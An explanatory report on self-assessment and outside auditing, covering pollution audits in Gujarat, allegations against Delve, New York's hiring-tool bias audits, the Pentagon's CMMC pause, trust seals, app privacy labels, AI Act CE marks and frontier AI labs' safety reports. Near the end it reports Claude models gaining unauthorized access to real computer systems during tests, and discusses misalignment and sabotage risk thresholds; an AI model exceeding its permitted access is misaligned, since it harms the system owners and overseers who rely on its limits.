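Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical spread between plants), and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

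Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. Using the same instruments, they reported more truthfully under the new system, in which the plant was no longer their client. The false readings were therefore not simply the result of poor skills or equipment.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers made most of them together. The repeat measurements may have mattered a lot, and without them the randomly assigned auditors might have been independent but lazy. The results also may not fully apply to AI. A technician can measure the particles in a chimney again the next day, but two competent auditors can disagree about whether a hiring tool is fair. The Gujarat regulator could also shut plants down, which gave their operators a reason to respond to an honest report.

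### The allegations against Delve

Companies that sell software to large customers often need a SOC 2 report, which gives an accounting firm's opinion on their security controls. Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells a platform that is supposed to use AI to make preparing for the report much faster. By March 2026, an anonymous writer working with other Delve customers had accused the company of faking much of the process. According to *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), the company wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had looked at the evidence, and audit firms then signed nearly identical reports for hundreds of clients. The writer based this partly on reports leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet.

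According to the writer, the platform also supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, ten standard risks and three invented security incidents, which the customer only had to accept. A public "trust page" showed the company as fully secure before the company had done any work. The page listed a penetration test (a simulated attack by specialists) and data recovery exercises that never happened. The list was the same when the process ended.

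According to the same account, Delve denied the allegations when customers asked about them and blamed jealous competitors. The writer is anonymous, hostile to the company and the only source for that version of its reply. These are accusations, not the findings of a court or regulator, and some of what the writer describes has an innocent explanation. Compliance platforms commonly provide templates, so companies that use the same templates and cloud services will produce similar reports. Similar descriptions of controls would therefore prove little, although identical test results at companies with different systems would be very hard to explain.

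If the central allegation is true, the reports gave hardly any assurance to the customers of the platform's customers, even if the auditors were formally independent. An auditor who signs a conclusion that the platform drafted is much like QinetiQ, which signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports.

The account also shows that no one had much reason to object, because the writer's employer got a cheap report quickly and its buyers got the document they had asked for. The writer admits that the company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them, and that the trust page helped it close deals. The quoted price had fallen from $15,000 to $6,000 during the sales call, with a second certification included. A buyer could have tested the report by choosing two or three controls at random and asking for the evidence behind them, such as the penetration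 testers' own report.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first American city to require outside bias audits of hiring software. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects men and women and people of different races and ethnicities, including combinations such as Black women. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software, although it may face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

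For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and candidate notices the law requires. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The more than 370 employers with no published audit did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer with no published audit may use no such software, may believe that its recruiters make the real decisions, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which. The researchers call this null compliance. The same discretion lets an employer whose audit goes badly conclude that the law never applied to its tool and publish nothing.

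The city's own enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the responsible department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years. Few complaints were to be expected, since rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about such tools to the city's information line, operators misdirected 75% of them. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

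"Potential" matters here because the auditors faced the same unclear boundaries as everyone else. But a few borderline cases can't explain a gap between one and 17. A law that requires an independent check evidently needs someone to confirm that the checks happen and to decide which tools it covers, rather than leaving that decision to the employer.

Even a perfectly enforced audit would cover only what the law specifies. The required comparisons don't include age or disability, so a tool could pass every one of them and still screen out older applicants. Independent testers have missed serious problems this way before. According to Raji and colleagues, the US standards institute NIST tested facial recognition software regularly for years without comparing how it performed on different groups. NIST made that comparison in 2019, after outside researchers had published their own, and found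 that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

### The Pentagon suspends its outside assessments

The US Defense Department had planned a much more thorough check. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program (CMMC) added few new security requirements for most contractors but made them prove that they met the existing ones. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the plan. From November 2025, contractors could still assess themselves. From November 10, 2026, many of those that handle sensitive but unclassified information would have needed an accredited outside firm to examine their records, interview their staff and test some of their controls. The certificates would generally have lasted three years.

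On July 13, 2026, the Department of War suspended the outside assessments before they became mandatory. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) says that self-assessments remain compulsory, the government will assess some contractors itself, and all contractors must still protect the information. The department argued that the program was driving innovative companies out of defense work. Stone's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) reports that some small suppliers had told Reuters they were spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on compliance and facing long waits for an audit.

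Officials also said there were too few assessors. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, compared more than 100,000 companies with about 100 approved assessment firms and said "the math just simply doesn't math". The 100,000 figure may be too high, since the department had expected most small businesses to need only the lowest level, which never required an outside assessment. But there was still a shortage, because assessors had certified only about 2,000 contractors between early 2025 and August 2026. At that pace, even 20,000 companies would take about 15 years.

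The number of certified assessors was growing, however, from 633 in late 2025, by CSIS's count, to more than 1,100 by August 2026, according to The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits the assessment firms. The Cyber AB expected to have enough by the end of 2028. The GAO had warned that the department had not shown whether the workforce could meet demand, and that using waivers to cover a shortage would undermine the program's purpose.

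### What the costs were for

The cost estimates in this debate cover different things. The Pentagon estimated that a first outside assessment would cost a small company about $102,000. About $31,000 of that would go to the assessment firm, and the rest would mostly cover staff time to prepare documents and take part. The Small Business Administration, the federal agency that represents small firms, put the total at up to $594,000, but CSIS points out that such totals include the cost of fixing weak security. Contractors that handle this information have had to meet the standard since 2017.

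The assessor's fee is therefore about a twentieth of the most widely quoted figure. A contractor that had truthfully reported meeting nearly all the requirements should already have paid for most of the rest. If outside assessments would force many contractors to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on security, either they had been reporting low scores or their scores were wrong.

Small firms still have fair complaints. Large contractors have been demanding the stricter level from subcontractors that don't handle sensitive information, in case they do later. A new company may also have to pay for secure systems and an assessment before it wins its first contract, while its established rivals already have both. Neither problem has much to do with whether an outsider or the company itself does the assessment.

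Contractors' comments suggest that assessment fees were only part of the burden. Internal Pentagon summaries covered 997 responses to the department's request for comments, according to *CMMC Pause*, in which the security company Hive Systems summarizes reporting by Federal News Network. Respondents often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some also mentioned the price of outside assessments.

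### The critics' answer

Critics argue that the department has gone back to a method it knew didn't work. "We are right where we were before we started," David Berteau, a former head of a contractors' association, told Washington Technology's *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not* (2026). In June 2026, a month before the suspension, the contractor Logzone agreed to pay roughly $500,000 in a case similar to MORSECORP's, settling allegations about a nearly perfect self-score that a Pentagon audit had found wildly inaccurate.

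In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found that all ten violated the standard. The standard has 110 requirements, though, so missing one minor item is enough to violate it. Jacob Hill, of the compliance firm Summit Seven, says in GovCIO Media's *Where the Pentagon's CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next* that government assessors often score a contractor 100 to 150 points below its own score. That would be a large error on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. But this is one expert's impression, his firm sells help with compliance, and the government may choose to assess contractors it already suspects.

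The Pentagon asked contractors whether they carried out self-assessments "only for compliance purposes", in a question that the SBA Office of Advocacy reproduced. The Cyber AB, which had to meet the same standard, replied that its own self-assessments had been less rigorous than the later outside ones. The organization exists to accredit outside assessors, so this answer suits its interests, but its explanation is still convincing. The IT staff who fill in the form report to managers who may see every gap as the staff's failure.

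Davies also objects that an assessment shows a company's security at only one point in time. That is true of a three-year certificate, but it is equally true of a self-assessment, and an outside assessor is more often right about that moment. Two lawyers, Ramish and Prince (2026), argue in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that the suspension may also increase contractors' exposure under the False Claims Act, the law used against MORSECORP. Without an outside assessor, a contractor may not learn that its score is wrong until the government or a whistleblower does.

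### Proposals since the suspension

In September 2026, Davies said that the department had received more than 1,100 responses and that over half favored the pause and some reform, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026). Companies that wanted to avoid an assessment had a strong reason to respond, so the majority is better evidence about the burden than about whether self-assessment works. Davies wanted to replace occasional assessments with continuous ones, and noted that the program did not address the machinery in contractors' factories.

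By late October, a Pentagon task force had set out several options, including clearer marking of sensitive information, more consistent guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security standards, and a narrower restart of the outside assessments. None had official approval by October 30, according to Hive Systems.

The assessment firms don't all agree. Schellman's *RFI Response* (2026) urges the department to keep the program but stop making companies prove the same thing twice, and to make the result less all-or-nothing. Redspin's *Reforming CMMC RFI* welcomes the pause, arguing that the current model can't serve more than 100,000 companies. CSIS suggests loans or grants for small contractors, which would address the cost of security as well as the cost of proving it.

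Leslie Beavers, a former senior Pentagon technology official, has proposed keeping self-assessments and having the government scan each contractor's internet-facing systems. Beavers thought this might get the department "80% or 90%" of the way. That seems optimistic, since a scan can't check most of the 110 requirements. But scans would be cheap enough to use on every contractor and would show which ones deserve a closer look.

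The department could add a random sample modeled on the Gujarat experiment. If it picked 1,000 contractors a year, assigned the assessors itself and paid them the estimated $31,000 per contractor, it would spend $31 million a year. Officials estimate that the full program costs smaller businesses more than $7 billion a year. The sample would show, to within about three percentage points, what share of contractors had seriously overstated their scores. Nobody knows that share now. The sample would be less effective as a deterrent, because each of the 100,000 companies would have only a 1% chance of being selected in any year. To address this, the department could select more of the contractors with the most sensitive information, or make the penalty for a false score large enough to deter companies despite the low chance of selection.

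## Publishing the result: badges, registers and the law on overclaiming

Few buyers will check a random sample of a supplier's answers. They see what the supplier publishes, which is usually much shorter than the completed questionnaire. A company might answer 200 questions about its AI product, admit to eight gaps and explain how it will close them. A month later its website shows a badge, a public register lists it at a certain level, and its sales team writes "recognized for AI security" in a bid. The questionnaire still lists the eight gaps, but a buyer comparing two suppliers in an afternoon may never open it.

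### TRUSTe's privacy seals

In the 2000s, websites could reassure visitors by displaying a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices for up to $7,999 a year. Microsoft and eBay both showed the seal prominently. Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with a seal deserved more trust than sites without one. (He was at Harvard Business School and is not the Edelman who studied symbolic compliance.)

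The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company that visited websites automatically and looked for bad behavior. It entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on a virtual computer and scanned them for spyware. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, used its ratings for about half a million popular sites and compared TRUSTe with a stricter competitor, BBBOnLine.

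| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Edelman found that sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Sites with the seal still did worse when he allowed for the sites' popularity, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

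A seal, like a green box on a dashboard, is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal appeared on 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites and only 0.17% of the trustworthy ones, so seeing it should have made a visitor slightly more suspicious.

The study doesn't show that the seal made any site worse. Edelman attributes its findings to adverse selection, meaning that the sites with the most to hide were the keenest to apply. TRUSTe didn't keep these sites out because it relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. In January 2006 its members included Direct Revenue, whose advertising software was known to install itself without consent and disguise itself as a printer driver.

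TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. So the company did check something, but a rejection rate can't show whether it rejected the right sites. A better defense is that the study tested sites on things TRUSTe never promised. TRUSTe had no rule against sending hundreds of emails a week, so a site could follow all of TRUSTe's rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman answered that visitors don't know the rules and take a seal as a general sign of good conduct. That seems right, and it applies to any badge whose name is broader than its criteria.

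BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and evaluated them in more detail. Edelman concluded that its seal had some positive value, but the evidence is weak because it includes only three untrustworthy sites. The difference was not statistically significant, and the estimate was in the opposite direction among sites with downloads or sign-up forms. The stricter process was also slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals when Edelman wrote. It later closed the program to new applicants.

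TRUSTe's terms and conditions did include a limit statement of a kind. They prohibited users from relying on its certifications, although the seal's only purpose for visitors was to give them something to rely on.

### What the regulator objected to

In November 2014, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that between 2006 and January 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised on its website. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had let websites describe it as a nonprofit after it became for-profit in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process, its corporate status or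 whether a company takes part in its programs.

The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had broken promises about its process. It did not have to show that the sites carrying the seal were bad or that TRUSTe's standards were low. If TRUSTe had promised to review each site only once, the missed reviews would have broken no promise, and the seal would have looked the same to visitors.

### Privacy labels in the app stores

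Apple began showing privacy labels in its app store in December 2020, and Google followed in 2022. The labels summarize what data an app collects and what the developer does with it. Developers fill in a form, and the store displays their answers in a panel of its own design, so a user could easily assume that Apple or Google had checked the answers. Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* found false labels within weeks of Apple's launch, and pointed out small print stating that Apple had not verified the information.

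Researchers can test these labels by running the apps and recording what they send. In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Konrad Kollnig and colleagues examined 1,759 iPhone apps. About a fifth declared that they collected no data. Roughly four in five of those contained tracking code, and about two-thirds contacted a known tracking company at launch. Some of these labels may have been correct under Apple's definitions, because an app can contain tracking code without using it, and Apple exempts some kinds of collection. But few users who read "Data Not Collected" would expect the app to contact a tracking company.

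The results for Google were similar. Ioannis Arkalakis and colleagues ran almost 5,000 Android apps for *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (2024) and concluded that 81% misrepresented what they collected or shared. Mozilla had earlier compared the labels of 40 popular apps with their developers' privacy policies and reported discrepancies in nearly 80%. Google objected that a company-wide policy covers many products, so it will list more data than one app collects. That is a fair criticism of Mozilla's method, but it doesn't apply to the 2024 study, because those researchers observed the apps running.

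Many of the errors are probably honest. Outside code was the most common source of the discrepancies that Arkalakis and colleagues found, and a developer who adds another company's advertising software may not know what data it sends. Tianshi Li and colleagues (2022) watched 12 iPhone developers fill in Apple's form and found that they often misunderstood its terms. Similarly, a business that builds its product on another company's language model may not know enough about the training data to answer questions about it on a form.

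### A badge graded by a language model

The Cloud Security Alliance's register of AI providers has the same problem at Level 1 of its program, STAR for AI, where providers complete the listed questionnaires themselves. The Alliance has tried to improve on this by basing its badge on an automated check by Valid-AI-ted, a grader that uses a language model. It introduced the grader for cloud services in June 2025 and extended it to AI in November.

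The model grades the written answers in the questionnaire. The Alliance doesn't describe it as using test results, system settings or anything else that could show whether an answer is true. In *Valid-AI-ted*, Jim Reavis (2025), the Alliance's chief executive, describes drawing on settings and audit logs as a future goal, which implies that the model doesn't use them yet. Suppose two providers both write that they check their training data for tampering before every release and that the head of security signs the results. If only one of them does it, the grades can't show which.

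The provider gets a private report with a score for every question. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's launch announcement, Alliance members can then revise and resubmit as often as they like, and other companies can do so up to ten times. Non-members pay $595 for their ten attempts and have a year to use them, according to the Alliance's *Submit to the STAR Registry*. The announcements mention a passing score but don't specify it.

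Repeated attempts make a pass less informative. Suppose a poor questionnaire has a 10% chance of passing on any one attempt because the grader is slightly inconsistent. After ten independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once would be 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, since the provider can use the feedback. A provider that closes a security gap deserves the higher score, but one that only rewrites its answer, perhaps with another language model's help, can get the same badge.

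The announcements also differ on what the badge means. When the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) extended the grader to AI, it wrote that the badge shows that a self-assessment has met its benchmarks for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity". A grader that reads answers can reasonably judge the first two. The launch announcement, however, promised assurance that the self-assessment "was performed with care and achieved a robust security baseline". A careless provider can still write a careful answer, and a company's own description is not enough to establish its security. When Google Cloud became the first company to earn the badge, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) praised its "rigorous safety practices", which the grader had not examined.

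Companies can exaggerate the meaning further. The software firm RegScale advertised its 97.7% score on the cloud version of the questionnaire as a sign of its "commitment to security excellence", in an announcement carried by MarTech Series. The score is a grade for written answers, but a customer could easily read it as the share of RegScale's security that works.

The Alliance calls the grader objective and accurate but hasn't given an error rate in its announcements. It could measure one by replacing some true answers in questionnaires with equally fluent false ones and checking how many the grader catches. The grader would presumably miss most of them, and the Alliance could then state that the badge doesn't show that the answers are true. A more useful test would compare the grader's scores with the findings of human auditors. The Alliance should be able to do this because providers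 at Level 2 need both an outside audit and a questionnaire that has passed the grader.

### The Alliance's case, and what Level 2 adds

The Alliance has a reasonable case for the badge. Its register held more than 4,000 assessments in 2025, and the quality of the answers varied widely, leaving customers to interpret them. Detailed answers are more useful to a buyer than "Yes, we follow best practice", and easier to check. If the grader leads thousands of small providers to write detailed answers for $595 or less, later checks become cheaper.

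This is a good argument for publishing the questionnaire next to the badge, and the register does publish what providers submit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Valkit.ai* (2026) also shows the word "Self-assessment" beside "ValidAIted", so an attentive buyer can see who wrote the answers. The argument is weaker if buyers filter the register by score before reading anything, as Reavis expects, because they would then be choosing suppliers by how well those suppliers write about security.

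When it launched STAR for AI, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) described Level 1 as transparency and Level 2 as independent validation. *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) explains that the first version of Level 2 combined a certificate for the ISO 42001 management standard with the graded questionnaire. An outside body therefore examined how the company managed AI, but the company still answered the detailed security questions itself. It could answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if it recorded the gaps and a date for fixing them. Zendesk, one of the first two companies to reach Level 2, nevertheless called the result "independently validated assurance".

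The current version of Level 2 is stronger. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Get Listed or Manage Your Listing* tells providers to have an accredited body extend its audit to the Alliance's list of AI controls. Since October 2026, if not earlier, the auditor has had to submit the certification, according to the Alliance's *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026). This makes it harder for a company to list a certificate that doesn't support the company's claims. A buyer should still check the date and scope, because a Level 2 listing from November 2025 may rest on much less outside checking than one from a year later.

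### CE marks that providers give themselves

The EU has built self-assessment into its AI Act. The law treats certain uses of AI, including hiring, credit scoring and school admissions, as high-risk and sets requirements for matters such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system meets these requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this alone, through a procedure called internal control.

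A company that sells software for ranking job applicants could add the CE mark, which also appears on toys and toasters, without an outside review of the software. It would check that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examine its own technical documentation to decide whether the software complies, and confirm that its development process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match that documentation. It would then sign a declaration of conformity, enter the system in an EU database and add the mark.

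Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are a partial exception. Their providers can use internal control only if they fully apply official technical standards or common specifications. Otherwise, they need an outside examiner called a notified body. AI inside products such as medical devices follows the rules for those products, which often require an outside examiner. When a notified body has taken part, its identification number must follow the CE mark. A missing number suggests that the provider assessed itself, though hardly any consumers will know to look for it.

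Providers of stand-alone systems like the hiring software were due to follow these rules from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the date to December 2, 2027. They also postponed the date for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The technical standards that companies would use to assess themselves were running late.

The Act gives a practical reason for relying on providers to assess themselves. Outside certifiers had long experience with machines and lifts but little with AI, so the Act limits their role "at least in an initial phase". The self-assessment is also backed by stronger legal obligations than a voluntary badge. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years and hand it to the authorities on request, and a breach of its main duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover,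 whichever is higher. Those penalties will deter false declarations only if the authorities inspect enough systems. This can easily fail, as it did in New York, where the city department overseeing bias audits waited for complaints and received hardly any.

The Act also exempts a listed system from the assessment if the provider itself concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this judgment, and a system that profiles people can't qualify. So a hiring product without a CE mark may be harmless, wrongly classified or unlawful, and an employer can't tell which from the website.

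People can easily misread the mark even when the provider has done everything properly. It means that the provider takes responsibility for the product's compliance with EU law, not that the EU has approved the product or that this hiring tool is fairer than another.

### Which laws reach an AI risk badge

Suppose the hiring software company also puts a badge reading "Responsible AI Verified" on its website. Whether this is lawful depends on who issued the badge, what it suggests to readers and who those readers are.

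The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices toward consumers that are always illegal, including displaying a trust mark without the necessary authorization and falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved a product. A company selling to consumers would break these rules if it displayed the Valid-AI-ted badge without passing, but one that had passed would be authorized to display it, no matter how little the grader had checked.

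A badge the company designed itself is a harder case, because the company needs no outside issuer's permission to use it. A regulator would probably have to rely on the directive's general ban on misleading statements and show that an average consumer would take "verified" to mean an outside check and might buy the product because of it.

Directive 2024/825, which has applied since September 27, 2026, is much stricter about sustainability labels. It bans them unless a public authority established them or they rest on a certification scheme. Such a scheme needs public terms, a procedure for withdrawing the label, and monitoring by a third party that is independent of both the scheme's owner and the company. Level 1 of STAR for AI would not qualify, because the only check comes from the Alliance's own grader.

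But the ban covers only labels about environmental or social characteristics. The directive's preamble lists equal treatment and respect for human rights as examples of social characteristics, so a "Fair AI" badge might well be covered. A badge for AI security almost certainly isn't, and "Responsible AI Verified" might or might not be. The rule is too new for courts to have settled the question.

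Both directives also protect only consumers, while most AI risk badges are aimed at businesses. The hiring company sells to employers, who would have to rely on the EU's weaker rules on misleading advertising between businesses, which contain no list of banned marks. Job applicants have the most to lose from a misleading badge, but consumer law gives them little protection because they don't buy the software.

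American law is broader in this respect. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, and the FTC has long protected small businesses as well as individuals. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead, and it considers a badge's implied claims as well as its explicit ones.

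The FTC has applied this law to companies that issue badges and to companies that make claims about AI. In 2010 it settled with ControlScan, which sold security and privacy seals to websites. Some of the seals showed the current date, although ControlScan was not reviewing the sites daily. The FTC also alleged that ControlScan had done little or nothing to verify some sites' privacy protections. In 2024 the FTC acted against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias. The agency alleged that the company lacked evidence for this, and the order requires it to have reliable testing to support any such claim in future. If the customer is the federal government, a false score can also lead to a case under the False Claims Act, as it did for MORSECORP.

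The hiring company would therefore be at some risk in the United States if it had only filled in a form and called the result "verified". A page listing security tests that never took place, as Delve's customers allegedly published, would be an easier case because the claim is specific and false. The law is least useful against a vague badge such as "Committed to Responsible AI", because a regulator would struggle to name a fact that would make it untrue. Such a badge may still reassure an employer almost as much as "Verified" does.

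## When frontier AI companies assess themselves

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, write a safety framework, which sets out the dangers they look for and what they will do about each one. They then report on how their models measure up, and a single report can run to a hundred pages. Such a report is still a self-assessment, and the company controls even more of it than a firm filling in a government questionnaire does, because the company also writes the questions.

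### How Anthropic judges its own models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its procedure in detail. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, covers only catastrophic risks and sets four thresholds. Two concern AI that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The third concerns AI with enough access and independence to plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely. The fourth concerns AI that could automate research in sensitive fields, including AI itself.

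Anthropic considers the research threshold reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. The second test is less precise than it sounds because the company has to estimate how fast progress would have been without automation.

Every three to six months, Anthropic's own experts assess its models and draft a Risk Report, which colleagues then criticize. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead.

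| Step | Who sets the standard | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold | Anthropic | Anthropic's experts, then the two officers |
| Testing the models | Anthropic | Anthropic, with outside testers where it sees fit |
| Judging whether the safeguards are enough | Anthropic | The two officers |
| Removing sensitive passages before publication | Anthropic | Anthropic, which discloses that each redaction exists |
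| Deciding whether an outsider must review the report | Anthropic | Anthropic |

Anthropic must get an outside review only if it concludes that a model has reached the research threshold and that the redactions would keep readers from judging the report's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the company's directors, can request a review at other times and must approve the reviewer. About once a year, Anthropic hires an outsider to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

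The company has some internal checks. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and staff can report violations anonymously. These employees know the models better than any outsider and could spot a false statement quickly, but many presumably own shares in the company.

### "Less confident" than before

Anthropic published its latest Risk Report in August 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, after a mistake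 in an outside firm's test setup left the models connected to the internet.

Anthropic also described an unreleased model, "Model 2", that its staff already use heavily. It wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports" because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in the models. These tests can show that a model has reached the top of their scale, but not how far its abilities extend beyond it.

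Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a worse rating and admitting the weakness of its tests. But "low" has no number, so a reader can't tell whether the risk rose by a tenth or tenfold. In April, Anthropic had called the risk from an earlier model "very low, but higher than for previous models". The risk could rise considerably before the label changed, as with the colors of a risk matrix.

### A survey of 16 employees

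When its tests stopped working, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, according to its February 2026 report. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, criticizes the survey on several grounds in its external review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most reassuring answer available was that the model had less than a 50% chance of being able to replace such a researcher within three months, so an employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 49% would have ticked the same box. One heading in the survey also referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which hinted at the expected answer.

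Five of the 16 at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been judging a different or easier threshold or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic strongly pressured them. Still, following up only the alarming answers corrects mistakes in one direction, because the company would not have contacted an employee who misread the question and gave too reassuring an answer.

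METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR based its agreement on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use won't exist for a model like Model 2, which the public never gets to use.

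The review was useful, but Anthropic had a good deal of control over it. Anthropic saw a draft and could have vetoed publication, though it did not, and it removed nothing. A veto would have been conspicuous because METR was free to say publicly that it was conducting a review. METR wants to limit the company's control to redactions in future. METR (2026) published two versions of the review, one on the report as it stood and one that took account of corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

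### Disputes over whether companies kept their word

A company that writes its own framework also interprets it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model with "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It said the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if such a model could also work autonomously for long periods, which it believed this one could not. OpenAI may well have intended that meaning from the start, but outsiders had only the published wording.

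In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians similarly accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international safety pledge. The company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, at first as an experimental version, and published details of its safety testing only weeks later. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments.

Anthropic's most serious dispute is about a promise it withdrew. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, even if that meant pausing. In February 2026, it replaced this commitment with goals it expects to meet on its own and recommendations for the whole industry. It still promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong safety argument, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi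 Mowshowitz objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Anthropic answers that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The argument may be right about safety, but it doesn't help someone who took a job at the company because of the old promise. Dropping the promise also makes "Anthropic follows its framework" a weaker claim than it was in January 2026. Anthropic at least publishes a log of its changes, so outsiders can see what it dropped.

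Anthropic disclosed another failure in its August report. Over eleven months, it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic introduced these filters in May 2025, and the report covers events up to mid-July 2026, so the eleven months must have included February, when the company gave its more favorable verdict. Self-assessment did eventually reveal the problem, but by then readers had relied on the February verdict for months.

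Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a disclosure is complete. Anthropic found the three cases of unauthorized access after reviewing 141,006 test runs. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that the company had not fully answered whether those were the only ones.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

Some outside groups grade the companies without being asked. The best-known scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six areas.

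| Company | Overall (4.0 = A) | Best area | Weakest area | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B- | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B- | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | Yes |
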